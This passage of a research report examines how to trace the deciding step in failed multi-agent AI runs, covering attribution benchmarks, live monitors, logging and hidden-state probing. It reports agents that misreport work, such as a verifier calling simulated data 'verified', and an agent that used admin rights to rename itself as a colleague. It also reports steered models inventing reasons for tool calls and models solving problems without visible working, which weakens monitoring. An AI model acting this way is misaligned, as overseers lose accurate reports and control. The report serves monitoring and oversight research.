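| Both checks must pass, and both wrongly pass a refund | 0 | 1 for each check |
| Both checks must pass, and both refuse a refund | 1 | 1/2 for each check |
| Either check can release the money, and both approve | 1 | 1/2 for each check |
| Forty refunds of 90 euros take one customer above 1,000 euros | 28 | 1/29 for each refund |
| The manager set no limit of 1,000 euros per customer | 0 | 1 for that choice |

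Part of the objection fails in the first row, where either check alone could have stopped the wrong refund. Adding the program therefore does not halve the employee's responsibility. Responsibility is diluted only when any one of several approvals is enough, as in the third row, and a shop can avoid that arrangement.

A low degree of responsibility is desirable for stopping bad refunds. Chockler and Halpern connect it with fault tolerance. In the second row, one check could fail and the other would still block the payment. This holds only if the checks use different evidence. If both rely on the subagent's report, a single misreading makes them both fail, and the report has a degree of 1.

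In the fourth row, eleven refunds total 990 euros and twelve total 1,080, so any one refund would have made the difference only if 28 of the others had been removed. The manager's choice made the difference without any other change, because a limit of 1,000 euros per customer would have prevented the outcome.

But the calculation identifies the manager only if somebody has included the limit as a variable. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of variables may not be obvious, so the result still depends on the observer's judgement. They also leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter for moral responsibility. A degree of 1 shows that an action was critical, but the manager may still have had a good reason for it.

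### Totals, whole runs and named owners

The most direct remedy for the forty refunds is a limit on totals, for instance per customer and per day. The payroll ceiling and the shopping budgets described earlier are examples. The gate has to keep the total outside any single run and reserve each amount before paying it. Otherwise, forty runs that start together could all read a total of zero and go ahead. A customer might still divide the claims among several accounts, so the shop may also need limits per product or for the whole pipeline. A faulty product could also lead to forty valid claims in a weekend, which is a reason to send the batch to a person at the limit instead of refusing it.

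That person should review whole runs, and sometimes groups of runs. Cordon, which checks all the steps of one task together, would have treated the forty refunds as forty separate tasks. Someone responsible for a day's refunds could look at the total, the customers who received the most, and a few runs in full, from the complaint to the order record to the payment. They would make fewer judgements than someone giving sixty approvals an hour, so they would have more time for each. But unless the shop holds the payments until the review, it will discover some mistakes after the money has gone.

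Someone should be responsible for configuration before anything goes wrong. Thompson admits that a search for the designers of a past failure soon runs into the problem of many hands again. Some designers have left, some knew about the flaw but could not fix it, and others could have fixed it but did not know. Thompson therefore proposes appointing people in advance to monitor the design and to change it or recommend changes. They should be independent enough to criticise the design and know the organisation well enough to see where it is likely to fail, though the people who know most are often the least independent.

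For the shop, this means recording who set the 100-euro limit, what volume of refunds they expected, and who has to review the limit when the volume changes. The shop should also log which version of the instructions, permissions and limits was in force during each run. It will then know whom to ask if, a month after the forty refunds, the limit still doesn't account for totals.

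## Can the deciding step be found from the log?

A month after the wrong refund, the shop's only remaining record of the run may be its log, where the software recorded each step. The shop can identify the last step before the refund from a timestamp and the person who authorised it from a name. The step that settled the outcome is harder to find, because a misreading that caused the wrong refund and a harmless lookup look much the same in a log. Researchers have measured how often people and programs can find that step by reading the log.

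### Three experts and 184 failures

Most of this research uses Who&When, a set of failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 logs of 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer realistic questions. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each a small team of agents for a single question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, was built by hand and has an orchestrator agent that directs several specialist agents, such as one that browses the web. The 58 Magentic-One runs last up to 130 steps.

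Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent and the step at fault, gave a reason, and noted whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, and checked a share of each other's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, and some disagreement remained when the others voted on these. Zhang and colleagues explain that several agents often make mistakes in one run, and choosing the most serious one can be subjective. The published labels are therefore a negotiated consensus. In another study, described earlier, experts who worked independently differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases.

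GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then looked for the labelled agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5 per cent correct, and reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step, with 14.2 per cent correct. These figures are averages over both groups of systems, with and without access to the correct answer. Random guesses would have averaged about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps, so the model did much better than chance on agents but barely better on steps.

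Every method's step accuracy was close to zero on the longest logs. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, reading the whole log at once succeeded in 43 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, but that window covers about a third of a typical run. Each method attributed more of the Magentic-One failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent, and so did the experts. A developer with many failed runs might therefore learn which agent to improve first, even if most of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

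### Following an error through the run

Later methods do better mainly because they trace how information moves between steps. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, named the labelled agent in 72.3 per cent of the 184 runs and the labelled step in 52.7 per cent. Their software builds a graph of the run before it blames anything:

1. A language model works out which kinds of message belong together, such as a tool request and its result, and a program links the matching steps.
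2. The model adds a link wherever a step uses earlier content, for instance a number that an agent copies into a calculation.
3. It lists the steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
4. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to the steps that repeated, worsened or corrected the error.
5. It compares the suspects and chooses one for which a correct alternative was available and would probably have led to success.

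In one run, the system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the system answered "five" at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out and counted the eleventh film instead. Because the graph connects the three steps, DeFA could check the agent's comparison against the table, and it attributed the error to step 16, as the experts had.

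For the refund, such a graph would run from the order record to the subagent's reading of the date, then to the word "eligible", and then to the payment call. If the log contains only the word "eligible", the graph has to start there and cannot show the misreading.

Better models explain only part of the progress. With GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best result, reading one step at a time found 27.2 per cent of the labelled steps and repeated halving found 31.5 per cent. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, as the original tests had, and found 50.0 per cent of the steps in the generated teams and 32.8 per cent in Magentic-One. Their method, EMFA, works backwards from the visible failure and separately searches for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. Without the loop search, accuracy on the generated teams fell to 33.3 per cent. EMFA did worse with three newer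 models than with GPT-4o, so its instructions may be partly tuned to GPT-4o.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a third graph method, CHIEF. It divides the run into subtasks, has a model write acceptance criteria for each, and looks for the faulty step only in the subtasks that fail their criteria. It also excludes errors that the agents later corrected.

### Training a model to find the step

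Replay offers more direct evidence than reading, but it is slow and expensive, so AgenTracer, a system from 2025, uses it to produce training examples. Jin and colleagues describe two sources for these examples. The software replays failed runs with a corrected step to find out which correction makes them succeed. It also plants faults in other runs, so that the faulty step is known from the start. A model with eight billion parameters then learns from these examples to identify the faulty step from the log alone.

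Another method, FAMAS, repeats a task many times and uses the variation between runs to estimate how suspicious each step is. Liao and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs the correct answer to the task, which people investigating a real failure often don't have.

Jin and colleagues' own system, ReCast, uses a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The raw hidden states barely distinguished the faulty step from its neighbours, so the team trained a small network on 2,540 successful and failed runs to bring out the difference, partly by measuring how far each step departs from the average step in a successful run. On 85 runs from another benchmark, ReCast ranked the step labelled as faulty first 36 per cent of the time and in its top five 78 per cent of the time. An engineer who can check five steps by hand may find that shortlist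 more useful than a single answer.

The table gives the percentage of Who&When runs in which each method identified the labelled step. The figures for AgenTracer and CHIEF are the ones Liao and colleagues list. Where a paper gives no overall figure, the last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their number of runs.

| Method | Generated teams | Magentic-One | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
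| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, without the correct answer | 15.3 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 | 32.1 |
| CHIEF | 45.6 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| EMFA | 50.0 | 32.8 | 44.6 |
| DeFA | not given | not given | 52.7 |

Small gaps between the rows mean little, because a method's score also depends on who runs it and with which model. The share of steps CHIEF found on the generated teams was 52.0 per cent in its own paper, 45.6 per cent in Liao and colleagues' list and 39.8 per cent when Jin and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

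### What a match with the label proves

The three Who&When experts judged from the logs which correction would have saved each run, but did not rerun the systems to check. A score of 52.7 per cent therefore measures agreement with the experts. When a method disagrees with them, it may be wrong or it may have found a better answer.

Programs are far better at finding errors that researchers planted. Deng and colleagues tested 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with planted errors. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found the faulty step in 69.7 per cent of them, compared with 17.9 per cent on the original benchmark. With DeFA it found 80.3 per cent. A planted error may be easier to spot because it interrupts an otherwise good run, whereas a natural failure often contains several mistakes, only one of which is labelled. The newer benchmark also accepts more than one answer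 for some runs. A shop's own failures will be natural, so the lower scores are a better guide to what it can expect.

*Who Broke the System?* reports that several attribution methods repeatedly blame the same kinds of agent by mistake, especially those that verify results or retrieve information late in a run. Earlier mistakes often first become visible in these agents' work. The employee at the approval screen in the refund pipeline could be wrongly blamed for the same reason.

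An imperfect diagnosis can still help. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's findings into a system that writes advice for agents based on past runs, and accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without those findings.

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University looked for where an error first entered a run, which need not be the step whose correction would have saved it. They wrote a protocol with 38 fields, including where the error began, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and whether anyone responded. They applied it to the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier, 88 of which came from Who&When.

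Claude, a language model, annotated the logs. A separate instance read each log from beginning to end without seeing the experts' labels, and had to tie each finding to a particular step or line. Nobody has yet measured how far human annotators would agree with the results, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. The runs were not a random sample, although those from Who&When were typical in length.

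In the Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run. Claude chose the same step as the experts in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The experts may still be right where Claude chose an earlier step, since an assumption can enter a plan at step 2 and do no damage until an agent acts on it at step 5. But the earlier choices show that an investigator who stops at the step the experts labelled may miss where the assumption came from.

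In 72 per cent of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, wrote that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected a loop and changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop.

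Developers also can't tell much about a failure's origin from its name. The failures in the 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification" had five different origins, including wrong decisions, invented facts and garbled hand-offs. A developer who reads only that a verifier failed doesn't know what it should have checked.

The study's most surprising finding comes from a text search of all the Who&When logs, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, or 45 per cent, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark attributes four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web browser.

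Those agents may have made mistakes. But a step is decisive only if correcting it leads to success, and nobody knows whether the corrected runs would have avoided the filter. Methods may score well on this part of the benchmark partly by attributing the harness's actions to an agent. The harness should therefore be a possible answer to which step was decisive, and the log should record its actions as steps.

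### Raising an alarm during the run

Finding the step after a run has ended does not recover the money lost. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to monitor a run as it happens. After each step, the model is given only the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the step and agent at fault.

The researchers taught the model to recognize the boundary by showing it pairs of histories that differed by a single step. The correct response was to continue if the history stopped just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm if it included the error. A second stage of training rewarded the model for naming the exact step and agent. The training data contained natural failures, labelled by a vote of language models, and successful runs in which the researchers had planted an error.

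On runs held back from training, AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of the sound runs and found the exact step in 59.5 per cent of the failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found the exact step in 54.0 per cent of the failures but raised false alarms in 43.2 per cent of the sound runs. AgentForesight's advantage was smaller on open-ended tasks, such as research questions, than on mathematics and programming.

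The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in ordinary use. The team had removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or strayed from their goal, but real agents often make such mistakes and recover. A monitor would have to distinguish those runs from the ones that go on to fail.

AgentForesight also scored 57.7 per cent for identifying the step on Who&When, higher than DeFA, even though it could not read later steps. But the percentages match 15 of 26 runs for AgentForesight and 14 of 43 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the models appear to have been scored on different numbers of runs. Who&When also contains no successful runs, so it cannot measure false alarms.

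An alarm must come before the payment to prevent it. An alarm raised when the subagent reports "eligible" still leaves time to check the date. For steps with outside effects, the monitor therefore has to evaluate the proposed call before the harness runs it.

### Trying help at every step

An alarm is useful only if something can be done when it goes off. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues measured this using 1,864 runs by two agents on simulated app, household and shopping tasks. At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on the goal, feedback from a critic, the next action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They let the agent continue each time, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

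On the app tasks, there was moderate overlap in which runs the four kinds of help could rescue, but little in which steps they helped most. Li and colleagues ranked the steps of a run by how much each kind of help improved the result, and the rankings correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The step where a critic's feedback works best is therefore rarely the step where a stronger model's action works best.

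A step may be decisive only relative to a particular correction, so two investigators with different corrections in mind can both be right when they name different steps. This is a problem for the view that one step settles the outcome. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one continuation and fail on the next from the same point. Running more continuations from each step would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

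The agent's uncertainty was a poor guide to the step where help would work. Li and colleagues calculated 14 measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Given one failed and one successful run, a classifier that combined the measures could pick out the failed run up to 73 per cent of the time. But the measures that were best at detecting failed runs were not the best at finding the step where help would work.

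When help came at a random step of a run that had originally succeeded, the success rate fell by up to 14 percentage points on average for one agent and 32 for the other, depending on the kind of help. Some of those runs might have failed on a second attempt even without help.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured results. It intervenes where the predicted gain is largest, under a limit on how many successful runs it may disturb. It improved the agents' scores in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. So a monitor can learn where intervening helps without first identifying the source of the mistake.

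### What the log has to contain

The four views need different records. Their requirements follow partly from the failures above and partly from what each view claims.

| View of the deciding step | What an investigator has to establish | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Last step before the effect | Whether the action that ran was the one somebody had permitted | The approved and the executed request side by side, with the result of the final check |
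| Step that settled the outcome | Where a different choice would have changed the result | The exact input to every step, and the versions of the model, tools and data |
| Step where a person authorised it | What the person knew and was entitled to permit | The screen as it appeared, the person's role and the answer |
| No single step | How several choices combined | Links between agents and between runs, and the settings in force |

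The exact input matters because it may differ from the messages that agents exchanged. The harness builds the input, and it may shorten a long conversation, insert a summary or leave out a tool's result. Without the exact input, an investigator cannot always tell whether an agent had the contrary evidence and never mentioned it, as in 41 of the Villanova runs, or never received it. An agent that ignored the purchase date needs a different repair from one that never saw it.

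An agent's own messages can be especially misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. From the agent's messages alone, it would look as if a colleague had never answered. The full log also contains the account change and the name of the person who received the question.

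The log should record the versions of the model and of each tool because either can change while its name stays the same. Suppose the shop reruns the refund on an updated model and the subagent reads the date correctly. Without the versions, the shop cannot tell whether the update fixed the misreading or the misreading happened by chance.

The graph methods use links between agents, so the log should give each hand-off an identifier and save the task both as one agent sent it and as the other received it. Comparing those two texts would have been enough to find the fault in the ten Villanova runs where a manager agent garbled the question.

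If the log stores the approved request next to the executed one, a program can immediately check whether they match. A difference in the amount, the recipient or the order number means something went wrong after the approval. If they match, as they did for the refund, the investigator can turn to earlier steps. The comparison has to use the full request, because a dialog that hides part of a command can make two different actions look the same.

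Even in a complete log, some entries prove less than they seem to. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual paper, matches common safeguards to the claims they can support. A hash, a short code calculated from a record, can show that nobody has changed the record since, but the record may have been false from the start. A digital signature can show which key signed an approval, but not whether the signer was honest. Nor does a recorded approval show that the person understood the consequences. The employee's click could pass all these tests without giving the shop any evidence of the purchase date.

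Nor can a log prove its own completeness. Brömme proposes measuring the coverage of events that the log must contain:

*C* = *M* / *N*<sub>expected</sub>

Here *N*<sub>expected</sub> is the number of such events that should have occurred, and *M* is the number of those with at least one validated record in the log. The expected number has to come from a source independent of the log. Suppose the payment provider's statement lists 60 refunds that each required approval, and the shop's log contains approvals for 57 of them. Coverage is then 0.95, and three refunds need investigation. If the shop counted only the refunds in its own log, it might find 57 approvals for 57 refunds and miss the other three.

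For the same reason, Brömme argues that the agents under observation should not have sole control of the log. A separate component, such as the gateway that every tool call passes through, can record what an agent failed to report. But more complete logs contain customers' messages and personal details, so the shop also has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

### Why replay stays imperfect

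With good records, the shop can test a suspect step by rerunning the pipeline from that point. More reruns reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot recreate every condition that affected the original run.

The outside world may have changed since the original run. The experts who labeled the Who&When runs sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. With a saved copy of each page, they could have checked this even after the site had changed. But a log can only hold the pages the agent opened. If the agent searches for something else in the rerun, it will need a page that nobody saved and will get the current version, if the page still exists.

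*Who Broke the System?* notes that correcting one step changes later prompts, tool results and how agents coordinate, so different versions of a replay can identify different steps as the deciding one. A rerun may also avoid a wrong refund for a reason unrelated to the correction. If the supplier has withdrawn the original model, the shop can only find out how the replacement behaves.

Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a key to each request so that the payment provider can recognise a duplicate. But an agent writes its request again and may word it differently, in which case a key derived from the first version may no longer match. This is a further reason to rerun payments only against a simulated service.

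People are the hardest part of a run to restore. The shop can show an employee the same screen again, but it cannot recreate the queue of other requests, the time of day or the employee's belief that the money was real. An employee who suspects a test may check for the purchase date, find it missing and refuse a refund they would otherwise have approved.

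## Does a model settle on an action before it states its reasons?

The refund log may include a few sentences that the main agent wrote before it drafted the payment call, for instance that the purchase is eligible and the customer should get the money back. Many models write such reasoning before they act, and a company can stop the payment by having a person or another model review the reasoning before the harness runs the call. But if the agent had settled on the refund before it wrote the first sentence, the reviewer is reading a justification for a choice the agent had already made. The choice would then occur within a step, at a point the log doesn't record.

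To look for that point, researchers examine the model's hidden states instead of its words.

### Reading a choice and pushing it

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights using examples whose outcome they know, such as whether the model called a tool after a request, and then test the formula on new examples. If the score predicts the outcome, the hidden state already contained information about it, though the model may not use that information.

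Activation steering tests whether it does. Researchers take the average hidden state in cases that ended with a tool call, *μ*<sub>+</sub>, and subtract the average in cases that ended without one, *μ*<sub>−</sub>. The difference is a direction, *v* = *μ*<sub>+</sub> − *μ*<sub>−</sub>. While the model works on a new request, they change its hidden state *h* to

*h′* = *h* + *αv*,

where a positive *α* pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative *α* pushes it away. If the model's behaviour changes, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction leaves it alone, then the direction *v* has some influence on the choice.

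### Tool or no tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small open models that reason in writing. Each test gave the model a request and a list of tools, and recorded whether it called one. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning. The probes predicted the model's choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case with a tool call higher than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

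The predictions got worse once the model began to write, were least accurate about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and were almost perfect by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. The hidden state therefore usually indicated the outcome before the reasoning began, but in a sizeable minority of cases it did not.

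The table gives the percentage of choices that changed under the strongest push. Each figure comes from 100 requests that the researchers kept out of the training data.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call became no call | No call became tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both models with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed no choices in either model, so a disturbance of that size does not flip the choice by itself. In two other papers, *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) and *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), steering along a single direction also changed whether models called tools.

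The reasons the models wrote after being steered are more worrying for anyone who relies on them. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that it had only the volume tool, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

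Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on a category for 58 of the When2Call cases in which a push made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish to support the call. A reviewer who read only the text would have found a reason for each call, but that reason would have had little to do with the push that caused it.

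These cases are artificial, since nobody steers a customer-service agent this way. They show that a model can give a plausible reason for a choice that something else caused, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

The steering experiment also does not show that the model had settled on its choice before reasoning. The researchers calculated the direction from hidden states before the reasoning, but they applied the push while the model read the request and at every token it wrote, up to and including the choice. A flip therefore shows only that the direction influences the choice at some point during the run. To test whether the state before the reasoning had already fixed the choice, they would have to push once at the start and then leave the model to reason undisturbed.

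### Reading the request instead of the choice

A probe can also score well because the request makes the choice obvious. In half of the BFCL test, no available tool suits the request, so anyone who reads the request and the tool list can predict most of the choices. The hidden state has to represent the request anyway, so a probe may pick up that information without detecting a choice.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for the choice between tools in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged the model's hidden states from two or three example requests for each tool. To predict which tool a new request would need, they found the average most similar to that request's hidden state. This worked, but a separate program that used only the words of the request predicted the right tool about as well.

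They then changed the order of the tool list, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. If the readout reflected the model's choice, it should match the answer given under the same order more often than the answer given under the other order. With Gemma 3 4B it did, by 172 cases to 75. The counts were tied at 76 with Qwen 3 4B and were 92 to 80 with Llama 3.1 8B, too close to pass the test the researchers had set in advance. For these two models, the readout may have reflected mostly what the request was about.

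The steering results are stronger. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering the model once at the end of the prompt made it name a chosen tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. At the last layer, steering only raised the score of the tool's first word. In the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues studied closely, it switched more calls than raising that score alone did, so part of the choice exists before the model starts to select words. But the models in this test named a tool without reasoning first, so the result does not show whether reasoning would have changed the choice.

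### Reading the next word

When a model weighs several options, it writes their names, and just before each name its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe at that point may detect the upcoming name and appear to have detected the model's conclusion.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the answer a model is about to name from the answer it finally gives. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and selected 353 runs in which it named a wrong candidate before it reached the right one. At the token just before the wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 per cent for guessing, and the second 22.1 per cent, against 18.6 per cent. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

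In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the hidden state before another's. The next name switched to the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent without replacement. The researchers treat this as exploratory, but it suggests that a monitor could mistake an option the agent is about to mention for the one it will choose. If the refund agent wrote "one possibility is to refuse", a probe just before "refuse" might predict a refusal in a run that ends with a payment.

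The same team found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The probe for the final answer beat the baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40 points. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions, and Han and colleagues could not identify which of these differences reversed the result.

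This critique weakens the tool-calling probe results from the end of the reasoning more than those from before it starts. Before the reasoning starts, the next words are the opening of the reasoning, not a tool call, so the upcoming word is a poor explanation for an AUROC above 0.90. At the end, the model is about to write the call or the reply, so near-perfect prediction would be expected regardless of when the choice was made. Upcoming words may also explain the dip at 5 per cent, because the hidden state may mostly encode the wording of the first sentences, which would make the choice harder to read but no less settled.

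### Choices that form late

Not every choice can be predicted well from a model's hidden state before it reasons. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent, for example when someone had stated a wrong fact. Before the reasoning, a probe on the hidden state predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the hidden state added very little. The probes stayed at about the same level a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

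Before the reasoning began, a probe correctly classified which of five kinds of situation the conversation contained, such as a factual error or an undefined term, about half the time, compared with a fifth by guessing. The probe became less accurate as the reasoning went on. The model seems to have identified the kind of problem first and determined whether to act on it later.

The reasoning also changed what the model did. At moments when it should have stayed silent, Qwen3-8B interrupted 99 per cent of the time without reasoning and 23 per cent of the time with it. However, with reasoning it missed 58 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken. Part of this effect came from the mere presence of reasoning, because cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with filler pushed the model back towards interrupting. The content also mattered modestly, because the first half of the real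 reasoning kept the choice closer to the original than filler of the same length did.

How late the decision comes can vary even for the same model and task. These figures come from short, reconstructed excerpts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal of the choice beyond what the text alone provided, though the choice was still much easier to read at the end.

A likely reason the studies' results differ is how much the model needs to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

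| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging whether sports statements are plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The answer was almost perfectly readable in advance on tasks where reasoning hardly helped, and least readable on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This pattern did not hold between models on the same task. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, more than any other model, yet its answers were also the most readable in advance.

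On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. An early leaning therefore differs from the point of commitment described earlier, because changing the reasoning can still reverse it.

Their steering results also call for some caution. Pushing along the probe's direction always changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction, but strong random pushes still flipped up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the model were reduced to guessing. Random pushes had a much larger effect here than in the tool-calling study, where they had none. In one model trained specifically to reason, neither kind of push changed many answers.

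### Ten runs of the same question

An agent makes many choices in a run and can settle on a course gradually. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* looks for this by comparing repeated runs. Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions ten times each, searching for documents as it went. At each step, the researchers measured how similar the hidden states were across a question's ten runs, and called high similarity "representational commitment". They then checked whether questions with similar states also had runs of similar length.

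At step 4, similarity and variation in length had a correlation of −0.35. There was no such relation at steps 1 and 2. The pattern also appeared in two other models. On a second set of questions, Llama showed it more strongly and one step earlier. So by about the fourth step, the agent was following a consistent course on some questions but still going in different directions on others.

Much of this happens because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and will probably continue in similar ways. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers took it into account, the hidden states did not measurably improve the prediction. The relation also appeared only on the easy questions, with a correlation of −0.02 on the hard ones.

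Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer, and hidden-state similarity did not distinguish these cases from correct ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Runs varied 28 per cent less when the agent was instructed at step 3 to commit to one strategy than when it was given neutral text of the same length, but the answers were no more accurate.

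The study also measured each hidden state after the agent had written its thought and action for that step, so the measurements can show when repeated runs converge, but not whether an agent chose an action before giving its reasons.

### Testing an agent that may already have chosen

Evidence suggests that when a small model makes a single, simple choice, such as whether to call a tool, researchers can often detect a leaning in its hidden state before it writes any reasons. They can sometimes reverse the leaning by changing the hidden state. The leaning is weaker or absent when the model has to work out the answer.

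These experiments barely test the conditions of a long pipeline, where tool results and subagents' reports arrive between steps and could each create a leaning or overturn one. In the closest test to a working agent, Wu and colleagues ran five models on 20 simulated airline tasks and replaced each tool the model chose with the one read out from its hidden state. Success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant, so the test does not establish whether the readout matched the choices that mattered. The largest model in Wu and colleagues' steering experiments had 27 billion parameters, and the two that Esakkiraja and colleagues steered had 4 and 9 billion. Results from models of that size may not carry over to the much larger ones that companies use. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In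 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A shop that rents its model usually cannot read the model's hidden states, but it can test for an early choice by changing the evidence. It could replay the refund with a simulated payment service, replace the subagent's "eligible" with "not eligible", and let the main agent continue. If the agent stops drafting refunds, the report could still change its choice. If it keeps drafting them and gives new reasons, it had probably settled on the refund before the report arrived, and a reviewer who reads its reasons would be checking the wrong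 thing. Comparing the payment call with the order record is a better check because it works whether the agent chose early or late.

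## Does the person at the approval prompt decide anything?

A program could compare the payment call with the order record, but the shop in the refund example relies on an employee who clicks "approve". On the third view, that click is the decision. For it to be more than a formality, the employee must sometimes refuse a bad request, and the software must then follow the employee's answer. Researchers have measured both behaviors, mostly with coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a refund pipeline would.

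### What people approve in Claude Code

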